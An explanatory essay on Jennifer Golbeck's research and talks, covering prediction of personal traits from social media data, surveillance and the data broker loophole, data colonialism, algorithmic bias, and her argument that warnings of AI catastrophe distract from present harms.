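# Jennifer Golbeck on AI harms, privacy and hype

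## Golbeck's research on inferring personal traits from online data

Jennifer Golbeck is an American computer scientist and journalist, and a professor in the College of Information at the University of Maryland. She studies what people's online behaviour reveals about them, including their personalities and politics. She also explains technology to the public, including in TED talks on data privacy (2013) and generative AI (2024), which produces new text, images or other content. Her 2026 TED talk was on data colonialism, the view that taking personal data for profit and control continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources. The privacy talk builds on research from the early 2010s in which several groups, including hers, predicted private attributes from social media profiles.

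Golbeck studied computer science and economics at the University of Chicago and received a doctorate in computer science at Maryland in 2005, under James Hendler. Her thesis dealt with how far a user of an online social network should trust someone who is trusted by a person they trust. Her curriculum vitae (Golbeck, 2023) lists a 2006 paper with Hendler on the same problem, an appointment at Maryland in 2007 and a full professorship from 2018. She later studied harassment and extremism. She edited the book *Online Harassment* (2018), and the recent papers in the online bibliography *Jennifer Golbeck* deal with radicalization, violent posts and misogynistic attacks on women in power. She also holds a master's degree in psychology from Harvard and one in AI ethics and society from Cambridge.

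### How trait inference works

Trait inference means predicting a personal attribute, such as personality or political leaning, from data that does not state it. Researchers first recruit volunteers who fill in a questionnaire and share their profiles, so that every profile comes with a known score. Software then turns each profile into numbers called features, such as the number of friends, the number of swear words and the length of the list of favourite books. The researchers use a statistical model to find the formula that best links features to scores. They then test the formula on people whose data was not used to fit it, because a formula with enough features can fit the meaningless quirks of any group. The usual method is ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the volunteers into ten parts, fit the formula on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has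 served as the test.

The standard personality questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (reliability and planning), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and moodiness).

In an invented example, extraversion is scored from 0 to 1. The training group averages 0.60, and the best formula is 0.45 plus 0.001 for every Facebook friend. Three new people have 50, 150 and 350 friends, so the formula predicts 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. Their questionnaires give 0.40, 0.75 and 0.85, so the formula misses by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, a mean absolute error of 0.10. That error has to be compared with the error of a guess made without the profiles. Guessing 0.60 every time misses by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25, or 0.20 on average, so the friend counts halve the error. If all three people had scored close to 0.60, a formula with an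 error of 0.10 would have been no better than guessing 0.60.

For attributes with two values, such as smoker and non-smoker, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the trait above a random person who lacks it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives two smokers scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-smokers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smoker has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a smoker and a non-smoker, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. This does not mean that the model labels 83% of people correctly.

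### Personality from Facebook and Twitter

For *Predicting Personality with Social Media* (2011), Golbeck, Robles and Turner built a Facebook application that gave 279 people a 45-question Big Five inventory and collected their profiles. The researchers dropped the 112 people who had written fewer than ten words, which left 167 people with an average of 42.6 words each. They ran the text through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as anxiety or swearing, and added features such as the number of friends and the density of the friendship network (how many of a user's friends are friends with each other). Sometimes whether a user had filled in a field was more useful than what they wrote. For example, 111 of the original 279 people listed a religion, but they used 82 different wordings, which is too many for statistics.

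The better of two prediction methods, which learns a set of rules, missed by about 11% of the scale on average. The researchers reported large improvements over a baseline but not the baseline's error, which can be roughly estimated from the spread of scores they published. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the mean score every time misses by about 0.8 standard deviations on average.

| Trait | Error of the rule method | Estimated error of guessing the average | Improvement |
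|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.099 | 0.120 | 17% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.104 | 0.128 | 19% |
| Extraversion | 0.138 | 0.168 | 18% |
| Agreeableness | 0.109 | 0.112 | 2% |
| Neuroticism | 0.127 | 0.144 | 12% |

The profiles improved the predictions by a little under a fifth at best, and by almost nothing for agreeableness. An error of 11% is less impressive than it sounds, because most people score fairly near the middle of the scale.

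Even this gain may be partly an artefact. The correlations between predicted and actual scores (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) ran from 0.48 to 0.65. But the features included five composites, each a regression of one trait on the rest of the profile data, and Golbeck and colleagues don't mention fitting these regressions without the people held back for testing. If they used all 167 people, the composites already contained information about the scores being predicted. This could have raised the correlations a lot, because with 69 original features and 167 people, a regression on pure noise would on average reach a correlation of about 0.64 with the scores used to fit it. The second method, a Gaussian process, predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar features, and its correlations were only 0.05 to 0.18.

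The links between single features and traits call for similar caution. Extraverts had more friends (a correlation of 0.19) and sparser networks (−0.22), which makes sense. People with longer surnames scored higher on neuroticism (0.18). The researchers suggested that a lifetime of misspellings might make a person anxious, or that the result might be a fluke. Testing 69 features against five traits makes 345 tests, so about 17 should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the paper lists about 20.

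A companion study from the same year used Twitter data. Golbeck's group made the predictions with a Gaussian process, using results from the same word-counting program, the sentiment of the posts, and features such as hashtags and links.

### Politics from whom people follow

Golbeck and Hansen estimated Twitter users' political leanings from the accounts they followed, without a questionnaire or any text. The method relies on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, for which the Knight Foundation (2019) quotes the proverb "birds of a feather flock together". Golbeck and Hansen set out the idea in a 2011 paper and developed it in *A Method for Computing Political Preference Among Twitter Followers* (2013). They started with members of the US Congress, whom the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action rates on their votes, and gave each Twitter user the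 average rating of the members that user followed. For example, a user who follows three members rated 90, 80 and 10 (invented numbers) gets an estimate of 60. They then averaged the estimates for everyone who followed a newspaper to score that newspaper's audience, which was their goal.

This design uses ratings of politicians but has none for their followers, so its error for ordinary users can't be measured or compared with that of guessing the average. Its accuracy depends on how far homophily holds. For example, a reporter who follows both parties for work is scored as a moderate, whatever the reporter thinks. Over a large audience, such errors may cancel out if they don't lean one way. The political scientist Pablo Barberá took the approach further in *Birds of the same feather tweet together*, which treats ideology as a hidden quantity and estimates it from which political accounts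 each user follows. He also states homophily as an assumption.

### The study of Facebook likes

The most famous result in this field came from another group. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers from myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. The data were "likes", which users click to endorse a page, a brand or a musician. The average volunteer had 170. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes. They compressed the columns into 100 components (roughly, bundles of likes that tend to go together), fitted regressions on those components and tested the regressions by ten-fold cross-validation.

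The AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for sexual orientation among men and 0.75 among women, and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans. For smoking, drinking, drug use and relationship status, it was between 0.65 and 0.73. The hardest trait to predict, at 0.60, was whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21. These figures did not depend on people announcing the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay, for example, had liked an explicitly gay page.

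Personality was harder to predict. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that the study's correlation of 0.40 means the two scores share 16% of their variance. Predictions with that correlation have a typical error only about 8% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. Kosinski and colleagues presented the openness result more favorably by comparing it with the questionnaire's own reliability, since openness scores correlated at just 0.50 when the same people took the test twice. That comparison is fair, but it partly reflects how noisy a 20-question personality test is.

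The curly fry finding comes from this study. Golbeck made it widely known in her 2013 TED talk but had no part in producing it. Among the best predictors of high intelligence were likes for "Curly Fries", "Thunderstorms", "Science" and the television show *The Colbert Report*. Only 1,350 of the volunteers had taken the intelligence test, and Science News described the links for fries and thunderstorms as weak. The researchers saw "no obvious connection" between curly fries and intelligence. A model can use such a link even if nobody can explain it, but there is then little reason to expect the link to last, or to hold in another country or among people who have heard about it.

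### From groups to one person

The University of Cambridge announced that the models had "proved 88% accurate for determining male sexuality". That figure is the AUC, which means that, given one gay and one straight man, the model scores the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. In practice, the model would have to classify men one at a time. In the study's data, 4.3% of the men were gay. If the model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off is set so that the error rate is the same for both groups, an AUC of 0.88 means that the model classifies about 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

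This is still a good result for an advertiser, since the flagged group contains three and a half times the usual share of the people sought. But it is a very poor one for a government or an employer judging one man, and even worse for the man. Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life "even if incorrect". I think this is the most important sentence in the paper for an argument about privacy, because a prediction doesn't have to be accurate to do harm.

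Golbeck's later work supports this. Golbeck (2016), in *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, compared scores from Receptiviti, a ready-made prediction tool, with questionnaire results from nearly 9,000 social media users. The tool's scores were off by 15 to 30% of the scale. If those users varied about as much as the Facebook volunteers of 2011, guessing the average score for everyone would have been at least as accurate. Golbeck also found preliminary signs that the tool could put groups of people in the right order, and suggested that this may be enough for many purposes.

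All these samples consist of people who chose to take part. Participants in the likes study were 25.6 years old on average and 62% were female, and people who install a personality test may differ from those who would never do so. A model that works on them could do worse on everyone else. But the evidence for some signal no longer depends on any one sample. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises, pooled studies of social media data and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. These are close to the correlations in the likes study and well below the 2011 Facebook figures, as one would expect if a leak had inflated the 2011 results.

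### Language models

A snooper no longer needs the volunteers, questionnaires and purpose-built model that this research relied on. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a person's posts and estimate Big Five scores on request. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33, about what the specialised models of the 2010s achieved, and GPT-4, the newer model, did better.

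Conversation can reveal more about personality than posts. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which people chatted with a language model. Correlations averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chat was set up to assess personality, and were lowest when the model acted as an ordinary assistant. Another study in the same review found mostly null or negative results, so the results depend a good deal on the text and the setting. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that most evaluations have used synthetic text or text labelled by crowd workers, which is a weak guide to performance on real speech.

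The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4 and may well do better, but the questionnaires limit their measured accuracy. If two sittings of a test correlate at only 0.50, as with openness in the likes study, even a perfect estimate of the underlying trait would correlate with a single sitting at about 0.71. When judging one person, knowing when to believe the estimate is a more practical problem. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also cites work by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4 inferred traits from written text with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. ChatGPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

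## The case for control over personal data, from "likes" to data colonialism

Someone can lose a job because of a wrong prediction and may never learn that it was made. Golbeck (2013) took up this problem in *Your social media "likes" expose more than you think*, a talk at TEDxMidAtlantic, an independent event under the TED name. She argued that people's online behaviour reveals facts they never meant to share, and that they can't foresee which ones. Because companies may use those facts against them, she argued that users should regain control over their data.

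### The 2013 talk

Golbeck's first example was a story she credited to *Forbes*, in which the retailer Target sent a 15-year-old girl coupons for nappies and cribs two weeks before the girl told her parents she was pregnant. Golbeck explained that the company used customers' purchase histories to compute a pregnancy score and a due date. The useful signs were purchases such as extra vitamins or a handbag big enough to hold nappies, rather than cribs or baby clothes. Such purchases mean little until someone compares them with those of thousands of other people. The story is weak evidence because one correct guess doesn't show how many women who weren't pregnant got the same coupons. But Golbeck's argument holds as long as a shop can guess at a pregnancy from purchases a customer would see no reason to hide.

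Golbeck's favourite example was the link that Kosinski and colleagues found between intelligence and liking a page about curly fries. She explained it by combining homophily, people's tendency to befriend others like themselves, with the way likes spread from friend to friend, much as diseases do. If an intelligent person starts the page or is one of the first to like it, some friends will see the like and copy it. Those friends are probably intelligent too, and so are the friends who copy them. The page ends up with an unusually intelligent following, even though its subject has nothing to do with intelligence.

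Golbeck offered this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. The study had so many likes and so few intelligence scores that some pages could easily rank high by chance. If the hypothesis is right, what a like reveals depends on who else likes the page, including people who like it later, though the talk didn't mention this. Even a user who checked carefully before clicking could not know what the like would reveal a year later.

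Golbeck then imagined starting a company that would predict how well people work in teams and whether they use drugs or are alcoholics, and would sell the reports to employers. She said she could start it "tomorrow" and that the people in the reports would have "absolutely no control". The science was weaker than her example suggests. Suppose that a tenth of job applicants use drugs and that the model has an AUC of 0.70, roughly the level of the likes study for drinking and drug use. If the model is wrong equally often about users and non-users, about five in six of the applicants it flags will not use drugs.

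US law also gave applicants more control than Golbeck acknowledged. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get written permission before buying a background report on an applicant. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won an $800,000 settlement from Spokeo, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data) that had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the Act. But Golbeck's worry still holds, because requiring permission gives little protection to an applicant who needs the job, and the requirement doesn't apply to an employer that runs its own model instead of buying a report.

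In the talk, Golbeck considered three ways to give users control. She thought law might be the most effective, but that Congress was very unlikely to learn the subject and pass sweeping changes. Social media companies could promise users ownership of their data, but that would mean giving up their main asset. The third way was for researchers to build tools that warn users, as they like a page, how much the click improves a prediction about drug use or behaviour at work. Researchers could also let people encrypt what they upload, so that chosen friends can read it and Facebook can't. Golbeck preferred this third way because the research resembles the work that made the predictions possible, and because scientists would find it interesting enough to do. If people hid so much that her own models failed, she would count that as success, because she wanted "informed and consenting users".

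This is a traditional view of privacy. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Is technology killing privacy* traces the idea of privacy as individual control over information to Alan Westin, who developed it in the 1960s in response to mainframe computers. But Golbeck's reasons for preferring tools are mostly about who would be willing to act, and they don't show that the tools would be enough.

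The philosopher Shannon Vallor pressed this point the following year in a HuffPost article, *Big Data, Democracy and The Path Not Taken* (2014). She praised the talk for showing people how little control they have, but argued that companies whose profits depend on the data would not give in when users got better tools. They would use their wealth, engineers and political influence to make the tools useless, and a disorganised group of public-spirited programmers could hardly count on beating them. Vallor objected even more strongly to the pessimism about Congress. She argued that a legislator's whole job is to learn about public problems and pass laws on them. If citizens stop expecting this, they stop demanding it, and the pessimism becomes "self-fulfilling".

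Events have partly supported both of them. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 and California's privacy law in 2020, which showed that legislatures could act, but Congress passed no comparable law in the decade after the talk. Encryption reached ordinary people, most visibly in 2016, when WhatsApp turned it on for all its users. Golbeck had put little hope in companies making such decisions, but this one worked because users did not have to turn encryption on themselves.

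### From likes to constant tracking

The data at issue in 2013 came from users' clicks, but by 2020 Golbeck was describing data that people produce without posting anything. In a TEDxYouth talk summarised in Maryland Today's *How AI Empowers Companies to Keep Tabs on You* (2020), she said that online trackers keep working after someone puts their phone on the bedside table for the night. Her main point, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *Jen Golbeck TEDx Talk* (2020), was that AI amplifies this collection because it can analyse more data faster and draw conclusions from it. This is a problem for the warning tools of 2013, because software can warn a user about a click, but a phone can log its location all day without one.

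In her 2026 TED talk, *How surveillance tech erodes your privacy*, Golbeck treats the usual advice to read the terms of service and think before sharing as inadequate. She argues that corporations and governments have built a system that tracks people's movements, searches and habits for profit and control. Her examples are licence-plate cameras, data from cars and phones, surveillance pricing (using data about a shopper to set that shopper's price) and government purchases of personal data.

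The best-known supplier of the cameras in the United States is Flock Safety. In Current Affairs' *Jessica Burbank on the Rise of Flock Safety and America's Surveillance State*, Burbank explains that the system also identifies a car's make, model and bumper stickers, and keeps them as a "fingerprint" of the car. Truthout, a left-wing news site, reports that the systems are in more than 4,000 cities and that police data from them has reached federal immigration enforcement without authorisation. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All*, mentions a Florida police officer accused of using the cameras to track his estranged wife's vehicle hundreds of times.

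One photograph of a car on a public road reveals almost nothing. The problem, as with the vitamins and the handbag, is combining many such records, in this case into a searchable history of where the car has been. In Software Engineering Daily (2025), a lawyer from the Institute for Justice describes the group's case against 172 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. The case relies on the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

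An FTC case also supports the claim about cars. In January 2025 the agency accused General Motors of collecting precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles and selling it to companies whose reports insurers used to set premiums. The company agreed not to give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

The evidence on surveillance pricing is less complete. FTC staff reported in the same month that pricing firms can tailor prices using details such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The staff used hypothetical examples, so their report shows that shops can buy such tools, but not how often two people pay different prices for the same thing.

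### The data broker loophole

Government purchases of personal data are the most serious part of the 2026 case, because the state, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police generally need a warrant to demand a month of someone's location history from their phone company. A judge must first find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

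But a weather app on the phone may also record its location, under terms of service that she accepted without reading. The app's owner sells the records to a data broker. AFT's *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age* describes how brokers package and resell such information, and how governments can access it. The agency buys the location history like any other customer. The records may carry a device number instead of a name, but the place where a phone spends every night usually identifies its owner.

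Agencies can argue that buying the data is not a search, because they forced nobody to hand it over. No judge reviews the purchase, and the woman is unlikely to hear of it. *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded, and did not address purchases. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 has a similar gap. It generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give the same records to other companies, which may sell them on. Community Networks' *Flock Off!* describes federal agencies using private surveillance data in this way to get around constitutional limits.

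In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to close the loophole by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases. The Senate never voted on it. People easily confuse the House vote on the bill with a 212 to 212 tie in the House that month, which defeated a separate proposal to require a warrant before officials searched intelligence databases for Americans' messages.

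Those databases fall under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 of the act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Michigan Public (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of foreign targets a year. Because the section expires unless Congress renews it, privacy advocates have used each renewal to seek broader changes to surveillance law.

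Congress let it expire in June 2026. Deseret News (2026) reports that a short extension needed a two-thirds majority in the House but got 198 votes, with 199 Democrats and 19 Republicans voting against it for different reasons. Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that talks had broken down over an appointment by President Trump, and calls this the first lapse since 2008. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, disputes that the appointment was the only reason.

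The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that court orders from March 2026 let the programme continue for up to a year, after which the stricter, ordinary part of FISA applies unless Congress passes a new law. The lapse also did not affect the data broker loophole, which involves data that companies choose to sell rather than communications that Section 702 requires them to hand over.

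### Data colonialism

Golbeck calls the whole system data colonialism, a term she takes from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. Couldry and Mejias (2022) say they began their work on it in January 2016 and first presented it at a conference in Colombia in July 2017. They acknowledge earlier and parallel research, though the London School of Economics (LSE, 2024) credits them with founding the concept. They presented their first book on it, *The Costs of Connection*, at Harvard in *Colonized by Data* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019).

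They claim that companies treat the data of everyday life as free to take, as colonial powers treated land and labour. A post on the LSE blog defines data colonialism as "a system for making people easier to use by machines". Companies can profit by using the data to influence what people buy and how they vote, or by selling people services that organise their lives. Data that a company never sells can still raise its share price, because investors expect the data to be valuable later.

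An ordinary privacy violation happens when someone learns or reveals a fact about a person against that person's wishes. Data colonialism is about who takes data, who profits and who gains power, and it can happen even when nothing private is revealed. For example, a musician who puts a song online has given up no privacy, but an AI company may take the song to train a model that competes with musicians. The Florida officer, if the accusations are true, committed a grave violation of one woman's privacy. The colonial critique concerns the network that had stored her movements before he looked.

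Many people object that the comparison slights the victims of real colonialism, since using Facebook is nothing like slavery on a plantation. In Numerico's *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias*, the two scholars agree that there is no one-to-one correspondence, but say that colonialism has always varied in its methods and intensity while its function, to extract and dispossess, stayed the same. They add that the violence continues along the old lines of inequality, for example when a worker in the Philippines has to watch traumatic videos so that users elsewhere don't see them. NPR's *Is your data getting colonized* (2026) also discusses these overseas workers, who earn less than their American counterparts.

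The reply answers the charge of disrespect better than the charge of inaccuracy. Unlike someone whose land is taken, a person whose data a company copies still has the data. They lose control over its use and any share in the profit, which is a real loss but a different one. The argument about overseas workers is stronger, because it involves poorly paid labour in formerly colonised countries. However, it fits Golbeck's talk less well, since most of her examples involve American companies and police watching Americans. For those cases, the colonial label adds little to a plain description of what is taken and who uses it.

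Another objection is that people accept these services, often gladly. Cotton notes that millions of people willingly hand their data to AI companies and confess things to chatbots. Couldry and Mejias grant that users may benefit and may not mind, but reply that others, such as gig workers, are harmed. LSE partly blames the "Accept" button, which lets companies repackage intimate information for profit. An essay in GOOD adds that the benefit of a service is easy to see while the harm is hidden, and that companies collect much of the data without any direct benefit to the user. The curly fry example also suggests that the harm is hidden, because nobody can meaningfully consent to an inference they can't foresee. The objection doesn't apply to licence-plate cameras, since drivers haven't accepted anything.

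### Individual and collective remedies

In 2013 Golbeck hoped that science would succeed where politics would not. In the 2026 talk, Golbeck still begins with the devices in people's own homes, but relies much more on residents acting together and on legislation, including a law to close the data broker loophole. This is much closer to Vallor's position than Golbeck was in 2013.

Trait inference is a good reason for the change, because other people's data can reveal the traits of someone who shares nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the population is liberal and half conservative, and that each friend shares a person's leaning with a probability of 0.7. A woman has never mentioned politics online, but five of her friends have, and four are liberal and one is conservative. Each liberal friend multiplies the odds that she is liberal by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the conservative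 friend divides them by the same number. The odds are then 2.33³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. The true figure would be lower because friends influence one another, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. She supplied none of the data, so no warning tool or encryption on her own account would have prevented the inference.

Leaving information out can also reveal something about a person, as blank profile fields sometimes did in Golbeck's 2011 Facebook study. Offline, other people's devices can reveal information about someone too. Science Friday cites a neighbour's doorbell camera and a grocery shop's security camera, and QOSHE's *How to Be Kind in a World That's Always Monitoring You* (2026) points out that people's phones and smart speakers also collect data about whoever is nearby.

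Individual measures still help. An essay from Stanford University notes that people who requested their files from the data broker LexisNexis have received long documents, and argues that limiting new data points limits exposure. Someone who denies a weather app access to her location keeps that app from selling it, which blocks the route described above. So individual control works fairly well for data that a person's own devices produce, but badly for data from friends, neighbours and roadside cameras.

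Rules about how data is used don't have this weakness. A law against buying location histories without a warrant protects a woman whether the data came from her phone or a camera, if it covers both. A law that barred employers from acting on predicted drug use would protect her even if the prediction was based entirely on data about her friends. Such laws are hard to pass, and Congress's record since 2013 gives some support to Golbeck's old pessimism. Local action is easier because a city council can end a camera contract without Congress, though the city's residents will still pass cameras in neighbouring towns that keep them.

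## Present harms and the claim that talk of AI catastrophe is a distraction

A lender or a court can treat someone unfairly even when all the data it uses is accurate and lawfully collected. Researchers call this algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in a system's outputs, often learned from past human decisions. Golbeck discussed it in a 2023 homecoming address at the University of Maryland that covered both chatbots and the software used in mortgage lending. Maryland Today's *‘Beyond the Field’ Homecoming Address Takes on Promise—and Risks—of AI* (2023) quotes her warning that AI "learns to replicate past decision-making" and so imitates "all of our biases".

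### How software learns old biases

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B, and all the applicants were equally likely to repay. Loan officers approved 80% of group A but only 60% of group B. The bank trains a model to predict the officers' decisions. It removes the group label from the data but keeps the postcode, and 90% of group A live in the north of the city while 90% of group B live in the south.

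The officers approved 78% of northern applications and 62% of southern ones, so the model scores a northern applicant at 0.78 and an otherwise identical southern applicant at 0.62. If the bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.70, it approves every northern applicant and no southern ones, which means 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap between the groups' approval rates has grown from 20 points to 80, even though the model's inputs never included anyone's group.

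Many details besides the postcode can act as proxies for personal traits. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study of AI, describes a correlation among Europeans between loan risk and whether people use a Mac or a PC, and whether their email address contains their name. Both details are signs of affluence. The report warns that a lender using such details may be breaking the law if they also correlate with race, even if they make its predictions more accurate. This is another case of trait inference, but it can happen without anyone at the bank wanting to know the trait.

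The bank could instead train the model on who repaid. That would help, but the bank has no repayment records for the good borrowers its officers turned away.

Software used in decisions about release from prison has a similar problem, because it is usually trained on arrest data, which depend partly on where police patrol. Here and Together's *How AI exacerbates racism* notes that some American judges consult risk scores at every stage from setting bond to sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores that one such tool, COMPAS, had given more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with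 that score reoffended at similar rates.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a tool is equally reliable for two groups of 100 people: in each group, 60% of those it flags are arrested again, as are 20% of those it doesn't flag. If 50 people in the first group are arrested again, the tool must have flagged 75 people. It flagged 30 of them wrongly, which is 60% of the 50 who were not arrested again. If 30 people in the second group are arrested again, it must have flagged 25. It flagged 10 of them wrongly, which is 14% of the 70 who were not arrested again. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can be fair in both senses. A court that corrects one kind of unfairness will introduce the other, so it has to decide which matters more.

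### Do guardrails against bias work?

According to BriefRead's summary, *Is AI Progress Stuck?*, Golbeck argued in her 2024 talk of the same name that guardrails meant to fix bias often fail or introduce new problems. One of her examples was Google's image generator. To counter bias, Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, which led it to draw Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. After users noticed this in February 2024, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

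One embarrassing failure doesn't show that guardrails often fail. Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide better evidence in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models to judge job applicants, changing only the details that signalled race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic material, such as a description of the company's culture and an order to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, which is hard to explain as the models simply copying past hiring.

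So far this supports Golbeck. But the researchers then found the patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them. This cut the gap to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. It was a better guardrail than written instructions, which had worked poorly, but it requires access to the inside of the model, which an employer paying to use a commercial chatbot doesn't usually have.

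### The distraction argument

Golbeck gave the 2024 talk at TEDxMidAtlantic, where she had also given her 2013 talk on likes. Most of it is about slow progress in AI, hallucination (false or invented output presented as fact) and jobs. But she begins with the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.

Unboxed AI's *Is AI Progress Stuck?* (2025) gives the fullest summary of this argument. Golbeck finds it odd that technology leaders describe their own products as a threat to humanity, and offers two explanations. The first is that companies benefit from the claim, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds enormously valuable to investors, and companies can make money before regulation arrives. The second is that AI takeover is a popular film plot. Meanwhile, she argues, people overlook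 harms that AI already does, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and biased decisions in criminal justice. The argument also assumes, though the summary doesn't state this, that attention is limited, so attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms.

Golbeck agrees here with the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argues that extinction warnings serve companies and distract regulators from harms such as discrimination and deepfake pornography. Winograd's *What’s up with AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about both "boosters" and "doomers" and lists surveillance among the neglected problems.

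### Who gains from the warnings?

Some companies plausibly gain from sounding dangerous. Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". But frightening people is a risky way to sell a product, since it may put off customers and invite regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, questions whether the warnings raised investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made people worry.

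Profit also cannot explain the warnings of people with nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and one of the most cited computer scientists, signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton also signed it, in the same month that he left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Even some sceptics think the executives are sincere. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, doubts that agents built on language models can create an existential risk on their own, but he thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic see themselves as something like prophets.

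Even if every warning came from someone who profits by it, that motive would be a good reason to look for independent evidence, but we could infer little from it about what the evidence would show. A firm that sells burglar alarms gains when people fear burglary, but we would still have to count burglaries to find out whether burglary is rising.

The argument over motives intensified in 2026, when AI companies asked for rules that would slow them down. In June Anthropic said it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such announcements as a way to manufacture public trust. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, let the government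 block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

Critics with very different politics had made this charge before. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the rules that industry leaders wanted for future rogue AI would "further cement their power". But the charge is hard to reconcile with Golbeck's explanation, in which companies make their money before regulation arrives, because a company with that plan has no reason to ask for government evaluators in its offices.

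The charge is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. Required risk assessments cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a small one, so they could protect the leading companies from competition. The charge is weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly bind companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rule that helps the company proposing it may still be a good rule, so legislators would have to judge each proposal on its effects.

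### The film plot

The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared some of Golbeck's irritation with Hollywood. They thought that stories of superintelligence were important but might distract from more pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk. Human-like descriptions of AI may add to the distraction by making imagined machine minds feel real, although *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that their causal role needs more research.

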